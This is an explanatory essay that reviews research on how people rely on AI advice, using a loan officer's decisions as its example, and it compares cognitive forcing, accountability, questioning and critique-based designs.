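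People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a bank that let its officers vote on a procedure might end up with one that catches fewer errors.

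None of these designs required people to explain anything. People who waited 30 seconds may not have used the time to study the meal, and people who made a first choice didn't have to give a reason for it. A written explanation could help more, because the officer would have to connect the facts on the form to a decision. It could also do harm, because people who explain a claim tend to become more confident in it. The results support interrupting an officer before she accepts advice, but they don't show that she should write an explanation during the interruption.

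Partial explanations are a little closer to a writing task, because they give people some of the AI's reasoning and leave them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested them in 2025 as a way to reduce overreliance. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) reports that people engaged with partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. If officers behave the same way, a question will prompt the least thought about the applications they find hardest, such as one from a self-employed applicant with three sources of income.

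### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they decided alone before seeing the recommendation. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In their last experiment, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, sometimes with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, in which case they could change their own.

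| Share of all decisions | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | does not apply | 1.92% |

Delaying advice reduced both overreliance and underreliance as a share of all decisions. Kokje and colleagues instead conclude that delay can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, because people who saw correct advice after a disagreement followed it less often than people who saw it immediately. But the people who disagreed had already reached the opposite answer, so they were bound to be harder to persuade. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong.

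The design's weakness was that it did not prompt people to look again when they made the same mistake as the AI. With these cases included, people ended up agreeing with the AI's errors in 2.82% of decisions, more than when they saw the advice immediately. Overall accuracy was 93.17%, not significantly different from accuracy with immediate advice.

Shared mistakes could be more common in lending, because the officer and the system use the same form. If the form doesn't mention that the applicant's last job change was a promotion, both may wrongly reject him. A question that appears only when they disagree would not catch this error.

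Letting people request advice has a different drawback. In another of the experiments, 80 people asked for the AI's answer on 27% of the pairs, and they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure and least able to spot a mistake.

### When explaining turns into defending

Kokje and colleagues' participants made their first decision by pressing a key. An officer who also had to write reasons for her first decision might find it harder to change her mind.

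In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards. The researchers then scored how many considerations people took into account and how well they connected them. Someone who wrote only that execution is barbaric got a low score, while someone who weighed the victims' point of view against the risk of killing an innocent person got a higher one.

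The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew the other participant's views moved their own towards them.
- People who didn't know those views, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways.
- People who had already taken a position mostly wrote thoughts that justified it.

People who expected to justify themselves knew this before they took a position, whichever order they followed, so advance notice did not stop them from defending a position once they had taken it. If the bank tells its officer every morning that she will have to explain her refusals, but collects her explanations after she has refused, she may still use them to defend her decisions.

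This is a problem for any procedure in which the officer decides before she sees the recommendation. Her first decision gives her something to compare with the recommendation, but also a position to defend. The bank could instead have her list the facts that favour each side before she sees the recommendation, without recording a decision. She would still do some of her thinking independently and would be less committed to an answer, though the experiments described here did not test this.

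The officer's audience matters too. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

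A loan officer usually knows what her manager thinks of the system, because the bank bought it and wants her to use it. The easiest way to satisfy him is to agree with the system. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, suggests that professionals respond to such pressure. It found that, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The bank might do better to have her reasons reviewed by a respected colleague from another branch who doesn't know what the system recommended.

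These political questions had no correct answers, so the 1989 experiment shows that accountability can change how people think but not that it improves their decisions. Studies of automation provide a better test. In *Automation*, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid didn't report it, from commission errors, in which people follow an aid without checking or despite evidence that it is wrong. She had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although their gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always accurate.

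In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in a simulator. Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible for flying safely, so the experimenters' demands added little. The officer is also a professional who answers for her work, so she may respond more like the pilots.

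### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely analyse each piece of advice and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a rival account, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, and rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

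Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route as a line through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall. In the first study, the line made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, where tracing the line was much easier than solving the maze. In later studies, people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

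The two accounts overlap. Evans and Stanovich also expect people to reflect more when motivated, so the effect of money doesn't show that people weigh costs consciously or precisely. The mazes also suit the cost-benefit account unusually well, because a line that crosses a wall proves the AI wrong. The officer can rarely find such clear proof that an applicant would repay.

Still, the account helps predict what a writing task would do. In simplified form, the officer checks a recommendation if

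p × q × V > c

where *p* is the chance that it is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *V* is what avoiding the error is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, she would find half of its errors, and she would do an extra hour's work to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes of her time. If it takes five minutes, she will accept the recommendation without checking.

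Now suppose the bank makes her write an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test a writing task, but their account suggests three possibilities:

- If she can write "amount high for income" without checking anything, she loses a few seconds and still doesn't check.
- If she has to write for five minutes whether or not she checks, the writing costs her the same either way and gives her no more reason to check.
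- If she can't give an acceptable answer without looking up the applicant's job history, she has to do much of the checking anyway, so finishing it costs her little.

On this account, what the bank accepts as an answer matters more than how long the explanation takes. The bank would gain more from asking the officer for one fact missing from the system's summary than from asking for 200 words. It could also use a conversational system that prompts the officer for a better reason when the first is vague.

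### Who responds to being made to think

If people avoid mental effort because they find it unpleasant, those who enjoy it should respond differently. Psychologists call this enjoyment need for cognition and measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants into a higher and a lower half. The table shows how often each half chose correctly when the AI was wrong:

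| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, advice shown immediately | 8% | 9% |
| Ingredient to remove, cognitive forcing | 29% | 26% |
| Both choices, advice shown immediately | 2% | 3% |
| Both choices, cognitive forcing | 11% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a higher need for cognition and could widen the gap between them and people with a lower need. Only the higher group improved significantly on the complete decision, but both groups improved significantly at choosing which ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points. This is fairly weak evidence of a difference, because the researchers tested each group separately and didn't test whether one improved more than the other. The higher group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the lower group rated both kinds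 about the same.

De Jong reports that the 2025 experiment on partial explanations found a similar pattern. Other studies have not. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications, most with help from an AI. People with a higher need for cognition were no more accurate and did not find the task less demanding (p = 0.78 and p = 0.47). Cau and Spano add that Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes.

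These results may be compatible. Cau and Spano showed people the AI's advice and explanations without a forcing step, so anyone could skip the effort, whatever their personality. Need for cognition might matter more when a procedure demands effort, as a writing task would. The bank shouldn't use a personality test to decide which officers have to write explanations, since the evidence is inconsistent and nobody in these experiments wrote one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people with a lower need for cognition. But De Jong cautions that experienced professionals may take the extra prompts as a sign that their employer doubts their competence.

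### Every application, or only some

Even a useful question may not be worth asking about every application. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only on the small share of cases where these designs are likely to improve the decision.

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. It reports low confidence in 200 of them, including 60 of the wrong ones. The officer would override 50 without any prompting, and 30 of those are wrong. If each explanation takes her five minutes, the bank's options compare as follows:

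| The bank asks about | Explanations | Hours | Wrong recommendations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 1,000 | 83 | 100 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 8 | About 10 |
| Low-confidence recommendations | 200 | 17 | 60 |
| Overrides | 50 | 4 | 30, all of which she has already rejected |

In this invented example, asking only about low-confidence recommendations covers three times as many errors per hour as asking about every application. This advantage depends on the system's confidence being lower when it is wrong, which the bank would have to check.

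Asking only about low-confidence recommendations also leaves out the errors that officers are most likely to accept. Cau and Spano found that the odds of following the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it reported high confidence as when it reported low confidence, and that people found the high-confidence decisions less demanding. People already hesitate when the AI seems unsure, but the officer would get no prompt for the 40 errors that the bank's system made confidently. Also asking about a few randomly chosen confident recommendations would cover some of those errors.

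A random sample covers few errors directly, but it might affect applications outside the sample. If the officer doesn't know which decisions she will have to explain, she has some reason to think carefully about all of them. The accountability research suggests telling her about the sample in advance and asking for her reasons before she decides. But if the question appears before she decides, she can tell which applications she won't have to explain. The bank could keep her uncertain by choosing the sample at the end of the day, but she would then be explaining decisions she had already made, and would probably defend them.

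### When only disagreement needs a reason

If a bank asks for reasons only when the officer overrides the system, it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. She can accept a refusal with one click, but has to write an explanation to reverse it. The rule does take little time, because overrides are rare, and it gives the bank a record of why she departed from the recommendation.

The cost-benefit account gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose she thinks a refusal has probability *P* of being wrong. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing an applicant are equally bad, and avoiding either is worth *V* minutes of work to her, the expected gain from overriding is (2*P* − 1) × *V*. If overriding takes no extra time, she should override whenever *P* is above 50%. If she has to write for ten minutes and *V* is 60, she should override only when *P* is above 58%. On a busy day, when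 *V* might fall to 20, *P* would have to be above 75%, so she would accept some refusals that she thought were probably wrong.

Asking a loan officer to explain why she overruled the system may have a bigger drawback than the extra time. Overruling it already makes the loan her decision, and a written explanation puts her reasons on file if the borrower defaults. She also knows that her reasons will go to people who chose the system, and Tetlock and colleagues found that people in this situation moved towards their audience's views.

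Discouraging overrides can still improve accuracy if the system is right more often than the officer when they disagree, but it doesn't help her spot the system's errors. In the invented example, the bank would collect no explanations for the 70 wrong recommendations she accepted.

A fairer rule would require an equally long explanation whichever way she decides. Writing would then take the same effort either way, so she would again override whenever she thought the refusal was more likely wrong than right. To save time, the bank could ask for an explanation only when her first impression differs from the recommendation, and have her write it before she chooses between them. It would also need to ask for explanations on a few random applications, to catch mistakes that she and the system share.

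How much an override rule affects officers depends on their workload and on what happens to those who disagree with a recommendation. The bank could measure this by requiring reasons only for overrides in some branches and for both acceptances and overrides in others, then comparing how often officers in each group reject right and wrong recommendations.

### When the question becomes routine

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment finished in about 15 minutes, whereas the officer might answer the same question for years. De Jong points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures effects within a single session, so it can't show whether they last.

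Time is the most obvious obstacle. If the officer handles 40 applications a day and each explanation takes five minutes, she will spend three hours and 20 minutes a day writing. Organisations usually adopt AI systems to speed up decisions, and de Jong argues that employees with productivity targets will struggle to justify a step designed to slow them down. Unless the bank gives the officer fewer applications, she will spend less time on each explanation.

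The officer may also stop thinking about the question. De Jong expects people to get used to repeated prompts and learn to answer them without reflecting, much as they dismiss familiar computer warnings. This prediction rests on analogy rather than measurements of people explaining AI decisions, but it fits the cost-benefit account. Once the officer has found a sentence that the bank always accepts, she can reuse it with almost no effort, while checking an application still takes as long as it did at first.

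Changing the question occasionally might help. De Jong cites a 2015 brain-imaging study in which people got used to computer warnings more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing. But new wording won't help much if people can still answer every version with "amount high for income". A question about a particular fact on the form, such as why the applicant left his last job, is harder to answer with a stock phrase.

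De Jong also suggests that professionals who reflect only when a system prompts them may lose the habit of reflecting on their own. But removing the prompts has risks too. A researcher reports in Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. An officer who never has to explain anything could become careless in the same way.

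Asking the officer for explanations less often would reduce both her workload and the repetition. If she had to explain one application in ten, she would write four explanations a day, which would take 20 minutes. She would have time to phone an applicant about one of them, and less need for a stock answer.

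## Responding to the explanation a person gives

A loan officer who explains four refusals a day may never get a response to her explanations. If the bank only files them, she does all the reasoning herself, but nobody points out her mistakes, and writing her reasons down may have made her more confident in them. The bank could instead have the AI system question her reasons, argue against them or correct them.

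Any reply takes over some of the reasoning. This table starts with the design that leaves the officer least to do and ends with the one that leaves her most:

| Design | What the officer contributes | What the system contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a likely mistake | A decision | A recommendation, and why it is better than the answer many people would give |
| Evidence for and against | A decision, after weighing the evidence | Evidence on each option, but no recommendation |
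| Opposing argument | A first decision | A case against it |
| Question | An answer | The choice of what to ask about |
| Critique of her reasons | A first decision and her reasons for it | Weak points in the reasons, and sometimes corrections |
| No reply | A decision and all the reasoning | Nothing |

Most of the experiments on these designs gave people AI help with a judgement, so they are closer to the bank's situation than the studies of elections or firefighters are. But few of them asked people to explain anything in their own words, so they are better evidence for the effect of a reply than the effect of explaining.

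### Contrasting the advice with a likely mistake

A system can respond to a person's reasoning without asking for it, by predicting what people usually get wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed reasons pilates would suit her. A contrastive explanation noted that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

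The researchers predicted the popular answer with a model trained on other people's unaided choices. Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right about 10 of the 14. These results take into account how well people did on the first five:

| What people saw | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, alone |
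|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | does not apply | 32% |
| Advice with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Advice contrasted with a likely mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Advice contrasted with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who read explanations that drew a contrast with a likely mistake learned significantly more than those who read ordinary explanations, but they did not make better decisions while they had the AI's help. The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable than the others, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the no-AI group.

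Contrasts may have failed to reduce overreliance because, when the AI was wrong, the alternative the researchers showed was wrong too, and usually worse, so people who compared the two had no reason to look elsewhere. The result in the bottom row is more surprising, because cognitive forcing, which included making people decide first, reduced overreliance on some decisions in the 2021 experiment on choosing ingredients but did not do so here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why someone's own choice was inferior was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing independently. People in that group also felt less competent and less free than those who saw a contrast before deciding.

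A loan decision has only two options, so the officer already knows the alternative to refusal. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrasts to be most useful when there are many options and the likely mistake is less obvious. The bank could still apply the idea to reasons instead of decisions. In training, for example, the system could point out that many officers count two job changes heavily against an applicant, then show how little job changes had predicted default among past borrowers.

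### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that AI systems present evidence for and against each option instead of recommending a decision. A loan officer, for example, would see that an applicant has no missed payments, which favours approval, and that he wants to borrow half a year's pay, which favours refusal. She would then weigh these facts herself. This resembles asking her to explain both sides, except that she reads the reasons instead of producing them.

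*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) cites one study in which this kind of support reduced overreliance and another in which it improved accuracy when the AI performed poorly. Buçinca and colleagues mention a similar result from fact-checking, where people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts if they saw both reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false.

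Tian and colleagues also tested Miller's proposal. They asked people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group of 97 saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and a confidence level. Another 97 saw only evidence for and against each price band. When people's first answers differed from the AI's prediction, they changed their answer to match it 41% of the time if they could see the prediction and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Both groups were more accurate than people who had no AI help.

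Withholding the recommendation therefore made little difference to how often people ended up agreeing with it. This is probably because the evidence came from the same model as the prediction, so people could work out which answer the model favoured. If the bank's system listed four facts against the applicant and one in his favour, the officer could easily guess that it recommended refusal.

### Arguing against the person's decision

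A system can also argue against a decision after someone has reached it. Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a "devil's advocate" of this kind with a large language model for groups that make decisions with AI help. Tian and colleagues describe the general approach as giving people evidence against their initial decision. The person must commit to an answer but doesn't have to give reasons for it.

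If the officer's first decisions are usually right, a system that always takes the opposite side will mostly object to good decisions. Always asking her why a refusal is wrong has the same drawback. Opposing arguments may suit a credit committee better, since members with private doubts about a loan may find it easier to voice them once the system has objected.

Tian and colleagues point out that these arguments are also limited because they usually come from the AI's own analysis of the case. An officer who refused an applicant because of his job changes might read a good argument about his savings and never learn that her reasoning about job changes was weak.

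### Turning an explanation into a question

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested whether people reason better when an AI presents information as a question than when it states it. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some read causal explanations from an AI system, and others read questions the system had made from the relevant information. The system was always correct. Participants who read questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

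Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives an example in both forms:

| Form | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. | 50% considered it logically correct |
| Question | One player of a violent game behaved aggressively. Should we expect the same of anyone who plays such games? | 70% spotted the overgeneralisation |

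Assuming everyone who didn't accept the assertion had noticed its flaw, the question raised the share of people who noticed it from 50% to 70%. These figures are for a single item. Danry and colleagues report the improvement for flawed statements, which could mean that people became better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or just more suspicious of all of them. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want to check more sources, which is consistent with either possibility.

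The word "anyone" in the example question also points to the flaw in the argument, which generalizes from one player to all players, so people only have to notice this and answer no. The lab calls such questions "AI-supported self-explanations", but the system has already found the flaw. A question like "What would have to be true for this to follow?" would leave people to find it themselves.

The method would also be harder to apply to lending. The bank's system could ask the officer, "He changed jobs twice in a year. Does this mean that anyone who does so will default?" The answer is no, but job changes could still be a good reason for caution if they make default more likely. Almost every good argument about a loan is logically invalid, because it concerns probabilities. A question that tests whether the conclusion follows with certainty would make her doubt good refusals as much as bad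 ones. It would be better to ask how much more often such applicants default.

Being asked questions by an AI may also help people judge better later without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed possibly fake news with a chatbot. According to MIT Media Lab, 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. They judged some items before and after talking to the chatbot, then judged new ones alone. Conner-Simons, in *Your brain on AI*, reports that they were initially 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but that by the fourth week they had become 15% worse at identifying fake news without it. According to MIT News, people did better alone later if the chatbot had asked them guided questions, though the questions could slow them down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to make them dependent on the chatbot. This is an association between conversation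 style and later performance, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of people randomly assigned to questions or answers.

### Questions for clinicians

Professionals may be less impressed by an AI's questions. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, describe a prototype based on a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain. It shows how likely each treatment is to work and adds five questions, including these:

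- When did the patient have his earlier operation, and on which part of the spine?
- Is his age of 47 relevant, given that 50 is a warning threshold?
- Can his expected recovery change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%?
- Does the prediction change your initial judgement, and if so, why?

The researchers wrote the questions after changing the system's inputs to see which ones affected its predictions. They then interviewed six spine specialists, who generally doubted the questions would help them reflect. The specialists already took account of facts such as earlier surgery, and considered others, such as age, less important. But they thought the questions could remind them to check something when they were tired, or help less experienced colleagues understand the system. They wanted questions that fitted the case, went beyond their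 standard reasoning and led to something they could do.

Fischer and colleagues recorded the specialists' opinions in interviews but did not test whether the questions improved decisions. The specialists could be wrong about what would help them, just as people in the 2021 ingredient experiment tended to do worse with the designs they liked. Still, an experienced loan officer might make the same complaint. If the system asks whether she has considered the applicant's income, she will probably say yes and learn to ignore later questions.

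### Replying to the person's own reasons

Several recent systems collect people's reasons before responding, and Tian and colleagues compare three of them. In the design by Ma and colleagues (2025), the person and the AI each give a decision with reasons, then discuss where they disagree. The other two systems do not reveal a decision of their own. ExtendAI, by Reicherts and colleagues (2025), gives feedback on a person's written reasons, and the system by Khadar and colleagues (2025) uses a language model to question the person's view.

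Suppose the officer writes, "He won't keep up the payments, because he can't hold down a job." The three designs might lead to replies like these:

| Design | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Discussing disagreements | "I also recommend refusal, but mainly because of the amount. Why do his jobs matter more to you?" |
| Giving feedback | "You haven't mentioned that he has never missed a payment." |
| Questioning | "How do you know that he lost those jobs?" |

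The last reply is the most likely to lead her to the promotion. She learns from the first reply that the system agrees with her, and she could then stop thinking about the case, even though her reasons differ from the system's.

A similar choice arises with written arguments outside decision support. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) presents a writing tool that can either display an argument's structure and check its validity, or ask the writer about the argument one part at a time. The display shows the problem at once, whereas the questions leave the writer to work out more of it herself.

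Tian and colleagues object that language models tend to give broad feedback because they draw on general knowledge rather than data about the particular decision. That is a reasonable worry about house prices or loan defaults, where a plausible criticism may be unrelated to what predicts the outcome. But general knowledge can also help. A language model could easily suggest that a job change might have been a promotion, which a model trained only on the bank's application forms could not do. Tian and colleagues did not compare their system with the three designs, so it is unclear which kind of knowledge is more useful.

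### Testing an argument about house prices

The system that Tian and colleagues built looks for weaknesses in a person's argument with a model trained on house sales. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect the argument.** The person chooses a price band, selects the facts that support it from a list of eight, and rates how confident they are.
2. **Test it.** The model calculates how confident it would be in the person's answer if it knew only the selected facts. It then adds or removes one fact at a time and recalculates.
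3. **Ask about a flaw.** If a change makes enough difference, the system asks how that change would affect the person's own confidence.
4. **Offer a correction.** The system reveals how the change affects its confidence and suggests revising the argument.
5. **Compare with past sales.** The person sees what the same change does to the share of similar houses that sold in the chosen price band, and can then revise the answer.

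If *y* is the person's answer, *E* the set of facts they selected and *j* a fact they left out, the model calculates

Δ = P(y | E and j) − P(y | E)

A value below −0.04 means the person overlooked a fact that counts against their answer, and a value above 0.04 means they overlooked one that supports it. The system also checks whether any selected facts weaken the argument and whether there is a strong case for a different price band.

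Suppose someone thinks a house sold for a high price and selects its living area and kitchen quality. To use invented numbers, the model's confidence in a high price might be 0.62 based on those two facts but 0.45 when the house's age is added, so Δ is −0.17. The system prompts the person to say how including the age would change their own confidence, then shows that the model's would fall by 17 points. Tian and colleagues call this counterfactual analysis, although it changes only which facts about the house are considered, whereas a counterfactual about the bank's system changes the loan application itself.

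Everyone in the experiment selected facts to support their answers, including people who had no AI help. The 402 participants each judged 20 houses. Those in the three groups with AI help received it for the middle ten, and the model was right about eight of those. This table compares the 97 people who saw the AI's recommendation with the 104 who received critiques:

| | Recommendation | Critique |
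|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Critiques reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and people found them more demanding. At these rates, if the AI got 80 of 100 decisions right, people would repeat about 2.5 fewer of its mistakes but reject about 6.3 more of its correct answers. This helps explain why critiques did not significantly improve accuracy, even compared with having no AI.

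The trade-off would be better with a less accurate system. If the same rates applied to a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, critiques would raise accuracy if the system was right less than about 62% of the time and reduce it if the system was right more often. At a bank whose system is right 90% of the time, critiques would lead people to reject more good advice than bad.

The critiques may not fully account for the lower overreliance either. People who received them never saw the AI's prediction, so they had no recommendation to accept. Withholding the prediction can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw evidence for and against each price band also saw no prediction, yet they switched to the AI's answer significantly more often than those who received critiques. But some of the errors that Tian and colleagues count as overreliance may have nothing to do with the AI, since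 a person working alone can make the same mistake as a model.

### Who benefited from the critique

Critiques significantly reduced overreliance only among participants who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the housing market, those with a university degree, and those who described themselves as very familiar with AI. People who knew less about housing relied on wrong predictions to a similar extent whichever kind of help they received. They may have known too little to judge the system's objections.

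The effect was largest among people who said they were very familiar with AI. They also judged prices better with critiques than without any AI help when the researchers gave each price band equal weight. But there were only 93 of them, roughly 23 in each group, and those who worked alone did worse than other people working alone. The researchers also compared many subgroups on many measures, so some differences probably arose by chance.

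A loan officer knows her subject, so she may have more in common with the people who benefited, but it is unclear whether she would welcome the help. Of the 102 people who compared the critiques with simply receiving a recommendation, 75 preferred the recommendation and 22 preferred the critiques. Some complained of too much information, and one said the critiques had made them doubt their answers more. Others liked having to think for themselves first. Judging houses with critiques had no significant effect on how well people judged houses afterwards without help.

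### When questions lead to the system's answer

A question can influence people as much as a recommendation can, and they may be less likely to notice. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Most of them then answered questions about it from a survey or a chatbot, and five of the questions were misleading. A chatbot powered by a language model amplified false memories. The questions were misleading on purpose, and remembering a crime is different from judging a loan, but a system that is mistaken could also ask misleading questions.

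Danry and colleagues avoided this problem by using a system that was always correct. Anyone who followed its questions would reach the right conclusion, so their experiment shows the benefit of good questions but did not test misleading ones. In the loan case, suppose the system wrongly refuses the applicant because it gives too much weight to his job changes. It would then ask the officer whether she had considered them, and she might take the question as a hint to refuse him.

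The house price system reduces this risk by having people answer before it reveals its own view. However, the comparison with past sales is not an independent check, because the model was trained on those sales. If a bank's past records contain few self-employed borrowers, both the model and the records could mislead the officer in the same way, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible.

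A more basic limitation is that the people judging houses could choose only from facts the model already had. An officer using such a system could select "two job changes" but couldn't enter "his last move was a promotion", the kind of knowledge that allows her to correct the system. The model would then assess her argument without her best reason.

The question about earlier surgery in the back-pain prototype suggests a way to avoid this problem. The original system took previous operations into account, but the clinicians pointed out that an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. Asking when the surgery took place drew attention to something the prediction might have missed. A bank could ask experienced officers to list facts that its form leaves out and turn them into questions, such as "Why did he leave his last job?" Unlike questions drawn from the model's inputs, these don't suggest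 an answer.

A language model could produce such questions automatically, but not all of them would be useful. Fischer and colleagues noticed that a few of their language model's questions referred to information missing from the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A question about missing information might reveal an error or waste time on something irrelevant. The bank would have to check which questions changed wrong decisions and which changed right ones.

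### Separating the reply from the explanation

If officers decide better after explaining a refusal and receiving a reply, the improvement may come entirely from the reply. An officer who reads that the applicant has never missed a payment might reconsider the refusal even if she hadn't explained it. In that case, the bank could give her the information without asking her to write an explanation.

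*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) shows how to separate the effect of responding to a person's explanation from the effect of giving one. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Some then talked to an AI that responded to that evidence, while others talked to an AI about something unrelated. Because both groups had explained their beliefs, a larger fall in belief in the first group must have come from the conversation. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people, so the experiment is a better guide to changing beliefs than to helping people reach their own conclusions.

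Tian and colleagues' experiment is similar in that everyone selected facts and only the help they received afterwards differed. It can therefore show what critiques add to an argument, but not whether producing the argument helped people. The contrast experiment has the opposite limitation, because nobody had to give reasons.

To separate the two, the bank would need four groups. Some officers would explain their decisions and others wouldn't, and half of each group would receive a reply. Officers who hadn't explained anything can't receive comments on their own reasons, so the bank could give them the reply it had written for a colleague who had reached the same first decision about the same applicant. Suppose these were the shares of correct decisions:

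| | No reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 86% |
| Explanation | 81% | 88% |

In this invented example, explaining alone adds one point, the reply alone adds six, and the two together add eight, one more than the sum of their separate effects. A bank that compared only the 80% with the 88% might credit the explanation with an improvement that came mainly from the reply. If the reply had raised accuracy only for officers who had explained themselves, that would suggest it worked because it addressed their own reasons.

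The officers who don't explain should spend the same time on another task that uses the application, such as copying the main facts from the form. Otherwise, the result could reflect more time spent with the application. The bank should also compare the groups separately on cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong, because a reply that only increased agreement with an accurate system would also raise overall accuracy.

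## Judging the quality of people's explanations

A bank can't judge its loan officer's explanations by whether her decisions are correct. She might approve the right applicant for a bad reason, or explain a case well and still follow the system's mistake. To find out what she understood, someone has to read and grade what she wrote, and the grader may overrate a fluent explanation.

In most of the relevant research, people choose between or rate explanations that someone else wrote. This is good evidence of what makes an explanation appealing but weaker evidence of what officers would write, and little of it tests how well anyone can grade their answers.

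### Plausible, faithful and useful explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation of a model's output. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects how the model reached the output, and useful if it helps people do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, as when the officer blamed a man's debts but the system had relied on his postcode.

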